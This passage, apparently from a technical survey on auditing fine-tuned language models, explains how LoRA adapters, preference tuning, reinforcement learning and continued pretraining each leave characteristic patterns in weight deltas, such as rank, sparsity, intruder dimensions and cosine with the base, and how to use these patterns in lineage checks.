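Training on shuffled words, which offer almost nothing to learn beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated deltas, with a single direction holding 9% of the energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. Altaf suspected that this direction simply makes common words more likely, and compared the strongest output directions of Qwen's down projections with token frequencies. In the last third of the network, the correlation averaged 0.33 for shuffled words, 0.25 for SFT and 0.19 for code. A push towards common words is therefore a widespread effect of fine-tuning and does not explain why the shuffled-word delta is so much more concentrated than the others.

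## What LoRA leaves in the weights

A full fine-tuning delta has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. A LoRA delta has no such tail before rounding, because LoRA can change each matrix along only a small, fixed number of directions. This makes LoRA the easiest kind of training to recognize from the weights, though merging, rounding and some common variants can make the pattern less clear.

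### How LoRA builds an update

For a frozen matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA trains a matrix B with m rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and n columns. Their scaled product is the weight delta:

ΔW = (α/r) BA

The developer chooses the rank r and the constant α before training. Hu and colleagues start A with random Gaussian values and B with zeros, so ΔW is zero and training begins exactly at the base model. While B is zero, A gets no gradient, so only B moves at the first step. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, that step gives

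ΔW = −η (α/r)² G AᵀA

where G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. Multiplying by AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies along the rows of A, which are r random input directions. A soon starts to change as well, but its random start can still affect the direction of the finished delta.

In LoRA, weight decay shrinks A and B but not W, so the delta lacks the uniform shrinkage of W that decay causes in full fine-tuning.

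Hu and colleagues divide α by r so that developers need less retuning when they change the rank. Common choices for α are r and 2r, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An auditor can't recover α from a merged checkpoint, because doubling α and halving B gives the same weight update.

### At most r directions, and zero elsewhere

A maps an input vector to r numbers, which weight the r columns of B. The change in the output is therefore always a weighted sum of those columns, and an input orthogonal to all r rows of A causes no change. This means ΔW has at most r non-zero singular values. Matrices without an adapter stay frozen, so their deltas are exactly zero.

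For a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix and r = 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, which together equal 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million weights. ΔW has at most 16 non-zero singular values out of 4,096, so its stable rank can't exceed 16, while noise of the same shape would have a stable rank of 1,024. Nearly every entry of ΔW is non-zero, however, so the fraction of exact zeros in this matrix wouldn't show that LoRA was used.

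An adapter has r(m + n) trained weights per matrix. For Llama 3 8B with r = 16, the totals are:

| Adapted projections | Non-zero cells in the grid | Trained weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| query and value | 64 of 224 | 6.8 million | 0.08% |
| all four attention projections | 128 of 224 | 13.6 million | 0.17% |
| all seven | 224 of 224 | 41.9 million | 0.52% |

All three choices are common. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and the example in the documentation for PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, uses query and value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists all four attention projections as typical. Ma and colleagues adapted all 560 projections of Llama 3.1 70B. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports putting rank-64 adapters on every linear projection of a mixture-of-experts model, including those of all 512 routed experts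 in each of 48 layers. A grid with two non-zero columns and five zero columns is therefore a strong sign of LoRA, but a grid with no zero columns doesn't rule it out.

### The tail that merging adds

A developer who publishes the adapter separately keeps A and B intact. Merging instead stores W + ΔW, usually in bf16, and rounding adds a small error to each entry. Suppose the weights of the query matrix have a typical size of 0.02 and the adapter has a relative norm of 1%. Then W has a Frobenius norm of 82 and ΔW has one of 0.82. Neighbouring bf16 values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so the rounding errors have an RMS size of about 0.000035. If they are independent of one another, they form a random matrix whose largest singular value is about

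0.000035 × (√4,096 + √4,096) = 0.0045

Only the merged file adds rounding error to the stored delta, because the base weights are already exact bf16 values. This error makes the delta full rank in the strict sense, with up to 16 LoRA directions and about 4,080 weaker ones. The weaker directions together hold about 3% of the delta's energy.

If the 16 LoRA directions were equally strong, each would have a singular value of 0.2, about 45 times the top of the noise, and the break after the sixteenth would be obvious. Real adapters are less even. Suppose each direction is half as strong as the one before, starting at 0.71. The eighth singular value is then 0.0055, just above the top of the noise, and the ninth is 0.0028, below it. According to *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026), a direction in a large square matrix leaves no visible outlier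 if it is weaker than half the noise's top singular value, and noise raises the observed value of a stronger one. The ninth direction would therefore appear at about 0.0046, barely above the noise, and rounding would hide the last seven.

Independent rounding is a good assumption when the typical change to a weight is at least half a bf16 gap. For weights near 0.02, that means a relative norm of about 0.3% or more. At 0.1%, the typical change is only a sixth of a gap, so rounding erases most of the adapter instead of adding noise to it. Something close to this happened with the Nemotron release in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, where only about a third of the adapter's norm remained after the merge.

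Ordinary adapters can be close to this range. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B using worked maths solutions. The SFT delta had a total norm of about 2.8, or roughly 0.0001 per weight, which is comparable to the gap between adjacent bf16 values for weights near 0.02.

### How variants change the pattern

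Several popular methods keep the product BA but change how they apply it to the weights. The table gives the delta each should leave in an adapted matrix before rounding.

| Method | Difference from standard LoRA | Expected delta |
|---|---|---|
| rsLoRA | scales by α/√r instead of α/r | rank at most r |
| LoRA+ | gives B a higher learning rate than A | rank at most r |
| AdaLoRA | allocates rank between matrices during training | low rank that differs between cells |
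| PiSSA | starts A and B from the strongest directions of W | rank at most 2r |
| DoRA | also trains a length for each row | low-rank change plus rescaled rows, usually full rank |
| Merge and restart, K rounds | merges each adapter before training the next | rank at most Kr |

With r = 64 and α = 32, the default in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, standard LoRA multiplies BA by 0.5 and rsLoRA multiplies it by 4. The larger factor makes very high ranks worth using. In *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023), rsLoRA with rank 2,048 reached a perplexity of 1.836, while the best that rank-4 LoRA reached at any learning rate was 1.863. An adapter of rank 2,048 can change half the directions of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so its delta may be hard to tell from one left by full fine-tuning.

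PiSSA's delta can have twice the adapter's rank because the adapter's product does not start at zero. PiSSA moves the strongest part of W, B₀A₀, into the adapter and freezes the remainder, W − B₀A₀. After training, the merged matrix is W − B₀A₀ + BA, so the delta is BA − B₀A₀. Each product has rank at most r, so a rank-16 PiSSA adapter can leave a delta of rank 32.

DoRA breaks the low-rank pattern more thoroughly. If D is a diagonal matrix with one scale factor per row, the merged matrix is D(W + (α/r)BA), and the delta is

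ΔW = (D − I)W + (α/r) DBA

The first term usually has full rank. It is smaller than the rounding noise in the worked example when the row scales change by about 0.1%, and as large as the whole adapter when they change by 1%. An auditor can estimate each row's scale from its dot product with the matching base row, divide the row by that scale, and look for the low-rank change in what remains.

*Beyond LoRA* (2026) compares single adapters with two merge-and-restart methods, CoLA (chain of LoRA) and RAC-LoRA. Six rounds at rank 16 leave at most 96 directions, still far fewer than 4,096.

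A developer can also train some parts of the model fully alongside the adapters. PEFT has a setting for this, modules_to_save, and another for training biases. Someone who adds new tokens might use modules_to_save to train the embedding table. The projections would then have low-rank deltas and the embedding delta would have no rank limit, which is an ordinary combination.

### Estimating the rank of a merged adapter

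An auditor can estimate r by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and computing the singular values of each nonzero difference matrix. The number above the rounding floor is a lower bound on the rank.

Training software usually gives every adapted matrix the same rank r, so comparing matrices helps determine it. If most of them have 16 singular values above the floor and the rest have 13 to 15, r is very probably 16. A sharp drop after the sixteenth value across many matrices is even better evidence, because nothing in full fine-tuning would cause one.

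Ahnouch and Elaachak simulated pure noise in 128 × 128 matrices and found that the largest singular value exceeded the noise floor given by the textbook formula in 12.9% of cases. At that rate, about 29 of the 224 matrices in Llama 3 8B would seem to have one extra direction. Setting the floor at a high value among the largest singular values of many simulated noise matrices avoids this.

The delta from full fine-tuning can look like a LoRA delta when it is so small that rounding hides most of its directions. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found only 3% of directions above the rounding floor. With 2,048 directions per matrix, that is about 61 on average, which an auditor could mistake for a rank-64 adapter. However, the singular values of a full fine-tune should decline gradually to the noise level, and the number of directions above the floor should vary more between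 matrices. A changed embedding table would also suggest full fine-tuning, unless the developer had trained it alongside an adapter.

Merging several adapters also makes the estimate less reliable. The sum of two rank-16 adapters can have rank 32, and it's impossible to tell from the singular values alone whether it came from one adapter or two. Some merging methods remove the low-rank pattern. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TIES, which keeps only the largest changes in each model, chooses a sign for each weight and averages the changes that agree with it. Because TIES treats every entry separately, the result will usually have full rank.

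Quantization can hide an adapter too. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a base model compressed to 4 bits. If the developer merges the adapter into the compressed weights and then converts them back to bf16, the delta from the original base also includes the compression error. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so this error is far larger than bf16 rounding error and could obscure the adapter's changes.

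A low-rank delta can also come from compressing a full fine-tune to a chosen rank, as Ryu and colleagues did to save storage, so low rank alone does not prove that a model was trained with LoRA.

### What public adapters look like

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to Liu and colleagues, who collected 958 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These 958 varied widely in their ranks and target matrices. The real variety is greater, because the collection left out other adapter types and any adapter with different ranks or α values in different matrices. Liu and colleagues also removed a few whose shapes didn't match the stated base model or whose weights were abnormally large or not valid numbers, so an odd adapter can be the result of a mistake.

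*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 8 to 64 as the usual range for the rank r, but an adapter's energy tends to be concentrated in far fewer directions. Ahnouch and Elaachak examined 684 matrices from 26 public adapters for language and speech models, and the median matrix had 95% of its energy in just three directions. An energy threshold is therefore a poor way to estimate r, and it is better to count every direction that stands above rounding error.

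They also tested which directions were stronger than in randomly shuffled versions of the same adapter. The median matrix had one such direction. In RoBERTa-large adapters trained on a single task with ranks 1, 8, 16 and 64, the medians were 0, 1, 1 and 2.5. The zero for rank 1 is probably due more to the test than to the adapter, because shuffling the entries of two vectors doesn't change their lengths, so the single singular value stays the same. These counts include only the directions that stand out from the shuffled versions, so they are no substitute for r.

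*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that, across 38 adapters, the adapter norm rose steadily with the number of training steps and did not indicate the training objective.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also change the singular vectors of the full matrix W + ΔW. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA often creates strong singular vectors unlike any in the base matrix. They call these vectors intruder dimensions.

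Shuttleworth and colleagues find intruder dimensions by comparing the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with those of the base matrix. They take the ten fine-tuned vectors with the largest singular values and compute the cosine of each with every base vector. If a vector's highest cosine is below a threshold, such as 0.5, it is an intruder. A vector can fall below the threshold even when the base vectors span the whole space. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all 4,096 base vectors has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each.

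Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama 2 7B adapters with ranks up to 256, and almost none after full fine-tuning. The contrast is weaker outside the ten strongest vectors. When they looked at a larger share of the vectors in the models trained on code, they found similar numbers of intruders after LoRA and full fine-tuning.

#### Rank, scaling and learning rate

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa models with α = 2r and found that intruders were common up to rank 16 and rare at rank 64. But they kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the rank-64 adapter had a learning rate 64 times lower than the rank-1 adapter. Higher learning rates create more intruders, so the drop may not be due to rank.

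Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, got the opposite result for Mistral 7B when they held both the learning rate and α/r fixed:

| Rank | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices with an intruder | 49% | 61% | 66% | 75% | 91% |

For the rank-256 adapter, halving the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ cut the share from 91% to 27%, and halving the rate again cut the share to 3%. At rank 64, rsLoRA raised the share from 66% to 96%, while DoRA barely changed it (64%).

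The choice of α also matters. With α fixed at 8, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at every rank. A large nominal rank can also go mostly unused. At α = 8, the delta of a rank-768 adapter had an effective rank below 50, compared with more than 100 when α was 2r and more than 400 for full fine-tuning.

#### When an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar also calculate how strong a LoRA direction must be to create an intruder. For a square matrix W with p singular values σᵢ, the threshold is

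θ = 1/φ, where φ = (1/p) · sum of z / (z² − σᵢ²)

and z is a value just above the largest singular value of W. The calculation assumes that the new direction is unrelated to those already in W. It is the same mathematics that determines when a LoRA direction stands out from rounding noise, except that W now takes the place of the noise. If the 4,096 × 4,096 example matrix had a noise-like spectrum, its largest singular value would be 2.6 and the threshold about 1.3. The example adapter, with a total norm of 0.82, could not reach it.

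This also explains why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In Xie and Alanwar's full fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the change in each matrix was spread over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and the strongest new direction was typically less than 1% of the threshold.

The formula predicted the strength at which intruders appear to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices in 18 adapters, and for 81% in six adapters from other developers. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices does about as well, at 83%. The formula's advantage is that it can also rank matrices, which a single guess can't do. The rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.66. Intruders usually appeared at 65–85% of the predicted strength.

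#### Forgetting, and what intruders are worth in an audit

Intruders cause some of the forgetting that follows fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix of a maths-trained Llama 2 7B to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%. In their RoBERTa tests, shrinking neighbouring vectors from the base model made forgetting worse. They also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging and restarting the adapter each time. Every task added intruders, and the model lost more of its earlier skills with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

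Xie and Alanwar strengthened the rank-256 Mistral adapter in different layers and compared the effects. Applying the strengthened adapter only in layers where it exceeded the predicted threshold raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.9 to 9,340. A change of the same total norm in the other layers raised perplexity to 39. However, the number of intruders is only a rough guide to their effect. *VeFA* (2025) also found intruders in LoRA models trained on standard language tasks, and some layers with few intruders had a large share of the update's energy in new directions.

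An auditor who has the base model should check the rank of ΔW before counting intruders. Using the same rank-256 recipe on each model, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91% of Mistral's matrices, 8–17% of those in Qwen and Llama models, and none in OLMo 2, so the absence of intruders is weak evidence about the training method. In a test with artificial updates, low-rank changes concentrated along W's strongest directions produced no intruders at any strength, though subtracting the base weights would reveal their low rank.

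## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning leave in the weights

DPO and reinforcement learning usually leave deltas that are small but not low-rank. The relative norm is around 0.1%, and in a bf16 release half or more of the weights are often identical to those in the previous checkpoint. The small size is fairly well understood, but the identical weights are harder to interpret because rounding and a real tendency to avoid certain weights would look much the same in the file.

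### Why these stages move the weights so little

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights less than SFT does, mostly because developers use much lower learning rates for them. Developers can raise these rates only so far. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Reinforcement learning also trains on answers the model generated itself, which requires a smaller change in its outputs. Suppose a model gives four possible answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and third are correct. Keeping only the correct answers gives target probabilities of 0.67 for the first and 0.33 for the third. The KL divergence of this target from the original probabilities is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. An SFT dataset that contains only the third answer also gives a target that is always correct, but its divergence is ln(1/0.2)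 = 1.61.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that the first kind of target is the closest always-correct distribution to the original. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods. The two that used the model's own answers matched the accuracy of the two that used fixed answers, with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Learning from wrong answers as well made little difference.

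Many recipes also restrain the outputs directly. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's outputs diverge from those of its starting checkpoint. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRPO clip each update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. DPO builds the starting model into its loss. But the KL penalty seems to have little effect on how many weights change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and found 69.8% of the weights effectively unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

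### Similar accuracy from a much larger delta

A model's weights can change a lot while its outputs change little, as Hoy and colleagues found when they compared GRPO with evolution strategies. Neither method used a KL penalty. On the arithmetic game, evolution strategies produced a weight delta 87 times as large as GRPO's but a smaller KL divergence from the original model (0.21 against 0.38).

Hoy and colleagues then continued training on maths, chemistry and reading comprehension. The table shows the range over the four stages, except for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, for which it shows the scores before and after all the training.

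| | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that moved by at most 10⁻⁵ | 88% | 2–4% |
| Stable rank | 60–103 | 1,078–1,100 |
| MMLU score | 77.5% → 78.3% | 77.5% → 73.8% |

The two deltas were nearly orthogonal, but models interpolated between the two solutions showed no sharp loss of accuracy. The extra movement in the larger delta therefore has little effect on the trained tasks, though it may have contributed to the lower MMLU score.

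If this model's typical weight is 0.02, the first-stage deltas have relative norms of about 0.08% for GRPO and 7% for evolution strategies. A dense delta of 7% would look like the result of SFT, so an auditor should ask which optimizer the publisher used before rejecting a claim that the model was trained with reinforcement learning.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released checkpoints from before and after training with seven algorithms. KTO, SimPO and ORPO are preference-tuning methods related to DPO. PRIME is a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The table gives the share of weights that count as unchanged at each of two tolerances.

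| Algorithm | Model | Unchanged within 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged within 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
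| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% | – |

None of these is classic RLHF with PPO. Math-Shepherd, the one plain PPO model, learned maths from rewards that needed no human annotation. The study provides no evidence about PPO-based RLHF, although Miahi and Belilovsky cite it as if it did. The models that *The Path Not Taken* lists under RLHF were trained with DPO and SimPO.

The headline figures use the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, which misses many real changes. Neighbouring bf16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart when their magnitude is below about 0.002, so a weight that small can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. With the stricter tolerance, the share of Eurus 7B's weights counted as changed rises from 4% to 28%.

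The same problem affects comparisons between papers. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the 10⁻⁵ tolerance and reports 77.4% unchanged weights for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-weight maths model. *The Path Not Taken* uses a test equivalent to exact equality and reports 53.8% for the same model. By that test, 36–92% of weights are unchanged in that paper's RLVR models and 0.6–18.8% in its SFT models. The shares for the two kinds of training can overlap, though. *Sparsity Curse* reports 60.4% for one SFT model and 46.5% for one reinforcement learning model.

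The unchanged entries are spread fairly evenly over layers and projections. Norm gains hardly ever change. In *Sparsity Curse*, the embeddings and output head also changed little under reinforcement learning, while SFT changed the output head substantially.

Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the deltas have 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank. This is weak evidence about their structure, because almost any scattered set of changes has full rank. If 5% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix change at random, each row has about 205 changes, more than enough for full rank. The GRPO deltas in Hoy and colleagues' experiment had low stable ranks, so a few directions can still dominate.

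### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues next tested whether it is enough to train only the weights that change. They trained a model normally, recorded which weights had changed, returned to the starting checkpoint and repeated the training with all other weights frozen. The restricted models did slightly better. With DPO, the average score was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for normal training. With PRIME, accuracy on maths problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%.

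The full and restricted models also had nearly the same weights, with 94.0% matching within 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the restricted run froze the weights that hardly changed in the full run. If these runs left as many weights unchanged as the released models did, only about 68% of the weights trained in the restricted run matched for DPO and about 59% for PRIME.

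Mukherjee and colleagues also report a 100% match within 10⁻⁴, but this is a very weak test. At their learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight needs about 200 full-sized steps in the same direction to move that far, so the starting checkpoint would probably pass too.

A subnetwork can be sufficient for RLVR even when its weights are chosen at random. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Nearly all of the 20 selections they tried matched or beat full RLVR, although any two had almost no weights in common. The restricted runs needed a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶. Performance dropped sharply when only about 0.01% of the weights could change.

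### The model's own answers as an explanation for sparsity

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparse updates come mainly from training on answers close to those the model would already give. Their best evidence is an SFT run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct answers, which left about 91% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for ordinary SFT. Their opposite example is Zephyr 7B, which they describe as trained with DPO on unfamiliar data. Its unchanged share is 6.8% in the paper's text and 7.7% in one of its tables.

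Mukherjee and colleagues' figure for Zephyr is doubtful. Shiromani measured Zephyr's DPO delta from its SFT checkpoint, along with other 7–8B DPO and reinforcement learning deltas, and all of them had at least 26% exact zeros. Counting changes within a tolerance as zero can only raise the unchanged share, so the two papers probably compared different pairs of checkpoints. If Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the original Mistral base model, the dense delta would mostly come from SFT.

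Learning rate is another problem, since released SFT and DPO stages usually differ in it as well as in their data. Miahi and Belilovsky varied the data more directly by training the model on answers from versions of itself up to 31 steps old. More than 98.5% of the bf16 weights still stayed the same at each step, so sparsity doesn't depend on the answers coming from the current version. But the older versions were very similar to the current one, so the test gives little evidence about data from other sources.

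### Avoided directions or rounded-off changes

*The Path Not Taken* argues that RLVR avoids the strongest singular directions of W, and that bf16 makes this visible but does not cause it. On this account, training on the model's own answers limits how much each step can change the outputs, and the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from directions where changes would have large effects. Rounding to bf16 then erases the small changes that remain in the avoided places.

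To test this, the paper rebuilds each matrix from its strongest singular directions and calls the largest entries of the rebuilt matrix principal weights. RLVR changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. But principal weights tend to be large, and rounding alone makes large weights less likely to change. Leaving out the small principal weights further reduces the overlap between principal weights and changed weights, which rounding would also explain. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same size would separate the two explanations.

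Which weights change depends on the base model. *The Path Not Taken* compared five RLVR models trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either model of a pair changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. Rotating or reordering parts of a layer before training reduced the overlap there to the chance level. However, rotating or reordering also changes which positions hold small weights, so the test doesn't show that singular directions are responsible.

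Models can share these positions and still learn different updates. *Sparsity Curse* compared DeepScaleR with another maths model trained from the same checkpoint and found their deltas nearly orthogonal at every layer. Rounding could produce both the shared positions and the orthogonal deltas, because a small update in either direction can move a small weight to a new bf16 value.

*Sparsity Curse* attributes failures in merging reinforcement learning models to their near-orthogonal updates. Merging two 7B reinforcement learning models lowered maths accuracy below the parents' average, while merging two SFT models raised it. But this compares only one pair of each kind, and the SFT models were weak before merging.

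Training experiments give the off-principal account some further support. Updating only the principal half of the weights worked worse than the other selections tested, though rounding could again be partly responsible. PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the strongest directions of W, was not clearly better than LoRA, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. Its adapter also starts with larger values, so the same learning rate probably changes W faster.

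The evidence that rounding produces the exact zeros is more direct. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in fp32 and got the same performance with no sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* reports that raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the average step of a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model changed over 99% of the fp32 master weights, but only 2.4% of the weights in fp16, 0.6% in bf16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

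Rounding is enough to explain most exact zeros. *The Path Not Taken* argues that low precision can't be the whole cause, because its training software kept the optimizer's calculations in fp32. But storing the finished weights in bf16 still erases small changes, as Shiromani's repeats of the OLMo 2 DPO stage showed. RLVR might still avoid the principal directions before rounding, but the nearly unchanged singular values and vectors of W don't show this, because any sufficiently small delta tends to preserve them.

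### Sensitive weights and the optimizer

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer another explanation. For each weight wᵢ, they calculate how sensitive the model's own answers are to it:

Fᵢ = average of (slope of an answer's log-probability with respect to wᵢ)²

The expected gradient gᵢ then has an upper limit:

|gᵢ| ≤ s √Fᵢ

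In reinforcement learning, s is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. Fᵢ is small when changing a weight affects the scores of all likely next tokens similarly. For example, if two tokens are equally likely and increasing a weight raises both scores at a rate of 3, their probabilities don't change and the contribution to Fᵢ is 0. If the rates are 3 and 1, the contribution is their variance, which is 1.

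In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1% of weights with the highest Fᵢ included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% by Fᵢ gave 85% of the improvement from full training, much more than training random selections of the same size. Adewuyi and colleagues got good results with random selections of that size, but they used a learning rate 1,000 times their full-training rate, which may explain part of the difference.

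The size of an AdamW step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so Fᵢ should predict the changes better under plain gradient descent. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), reinforcement learning changed about 10% of Qwen3-8B's weights with AdamW but only 0.01% with stochastic gradient descent.

Shiromani's DPO runs on OLMo 2 1B also suggest that AdamW evens out the changes. With fp32 master weights and the standard loss, the squared change was about as concentrated on sensitive weights as in a random delta (0.92 to 1.02 times). With the released recipe, it was 1.27 times as concentrated as in a random delta.

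### Expected profiles

| Training | Relative norm | Unchanged entries in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and related methods | about 0.04–0.14% | usually 40–90% |
| RLVR with AdamW | about 0.03–0.15% | usually 36–92% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | no published range | 69–91% within 10⁻⁵ |
| Evolution strategies | roughly 7% in one case | 2–4% within 10⁻⁵ |

Classic RLHF with PPO probably resembles RLVR if the learning rate and number of steps are similar, but this is a guess based on the training method. For all gradient-based methods, an auditor should expect changes in nearly every projection and very few in the norm gains. The same applies to most mixture-of-experts models. In *SparseRL-Sync*, 98% of the expert matrices changed at each of ten consecutive updates, so an expert with no changes would be unusual unless the developer had frozen it.

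Longer runs usually leave fewer weights exactly unchanged. Among models trained from the same 1.5B checkpoint, *The Path Not Taken* reports 46–54% of weights unchanged after three ordinary RLVR runs and 36–38% for the two ProRL models, the first of which trained for more than 3,000 steps. Length alone doesn't determine the share, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged, to within 10⁻⁵, after about 8,000 steps.

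Raising the learning rate makes the delta larger and leaves fewer zeros in it, unless the developer also restricts which weights can change. Adewuyi and colleagues' method would leave 99% of the weights unchanged and change the rest by unusually large amounts. If each trained weight moved 100 times as far as in full training, the delta's norm would be about ten times as large.

Saving the weights in fp32 removes most exact zeros from the delta without much effect on its norm. A dense fp32 delta is therefore consistent with ordinary reinforcement learning. If an fp32 delta has many exact zeros, the auditor should check whether the weights were converted from bf16, which leaves the last 16 bits of every number zero. If they weren't, the developer may have frozen some of the weights.

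## Continued pretraining, domain adaptation and new vocabulary

Continued pretraining usually leaves a large delta in which almost no weight keeps its old value, the opposite of what DPO or reinforcement learning leaves. This is mainly because developers who continue pretraining use higher learning rates and many more steps. The new text itself matters less. In Altaf's short matched runs, Wikipedia text moved the weights only slightly further than instructions did.

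In a typical recipe from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on Basque text for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. The learning rate rose to 10⁻⁴ and then fell along a cosine curve. If the steps pointed in random directions, a typical weight would move by about 0.006, or 30% of a weight of 0.02. For Altaf's SFT run, which took 1,840 steps at a fifth of that peak rate, the same estimate gives 0.0005, very close to the measured RMS change.

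These large movements also explain why the delta is dense. A weight near 0.02 that moves by 0.006 crosses about 50 bf16 values, and fewer than 1% of such weights would round back to their starting value.

Weight decay also contributes more to the delta over a long run. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) teaches a mixture-of-experts model new languages using a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1. Over 10,000 steps at that rate, decay would shrink every weight by almost 10%.

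### Specialist models and the lineage check

The Qwen2.5 coding and maths specialists in Altaf's sample have some of the largest measured deltas, with relative norms of 89–156% and cosines of 0.20–0.60. Only 0.1–0.2% of the entries in these deltas are exactly zero.

Cosines this low force the relative norm to be near 1 unless the weights also shrink or grow a lot. Suppose a trained matrix has the same norm as the base matrix W and a cosine of 0.58 with it. It then consists of 0.58 W plus a new part orthogonal to W, whose norm is 0.81 times that of W. Subtracting W leaves −0.42 W plus the new part, with a relative norm of

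√(0.42² + 0.81²) ≈ 0.91

To reach 156%, the maths model's weights must have grown to at least 1.4 times the base's norm.

Weight decay could account for much of the lost part of W. With a coefficient of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 10⁻⁴, decay alone would shrink W to 0.58 of its size in about 54,000 steps.

A lineage check therefore needs a lower cosine threshold for specialists than for chat models. Ordinary instruct releases have cosines of about 0.99 or more with their base, and a threshold that high would reject every one of these specialists. A much lower one is safe because even a cosine of 0.20 is hundreds of times what chance would produce.

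Two specialists trained from the same base can look much less related to each other than to the base. If training changed their weights in independent ways, the cosine between the two specialists' weights is the product of their cosines with the base, or about 0.12 for cosines of 0.58 and 0.20. The base should still have the highest cosine with each specialist.

Wang reports higher cosines with the base, from 0.53 to 0.75, for four Coder and Math models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. These averages include vectors such as the norm gains, which can change direction much less than the matrices. A Qwen2.5 layer has seven projections and five vectors (two norms and three biases). If the projections had a cosine of 0.20 with the base and the vectors a cosine of 1, the average would be 0.53. For three of the four models, Wang's relative norms are about half the values expected from the cosines.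 They would match the cosines if Wang divided by the sum of the two models' norms instead of by the base's norm.

Reordering attention heads can also produce a low cosine. Wang shuffled the heads of three instruct models without changing what the models compute, and the cosine of the attention matrices fell from above 0.999 to 0.07–0.15. Comparing heads one at a time distinguishes shuffling from long training. A shuffled head almost exactly matches some head in the base model, usually at another position, whereas a head changed by long training should moderately match the base model's head at the same position.

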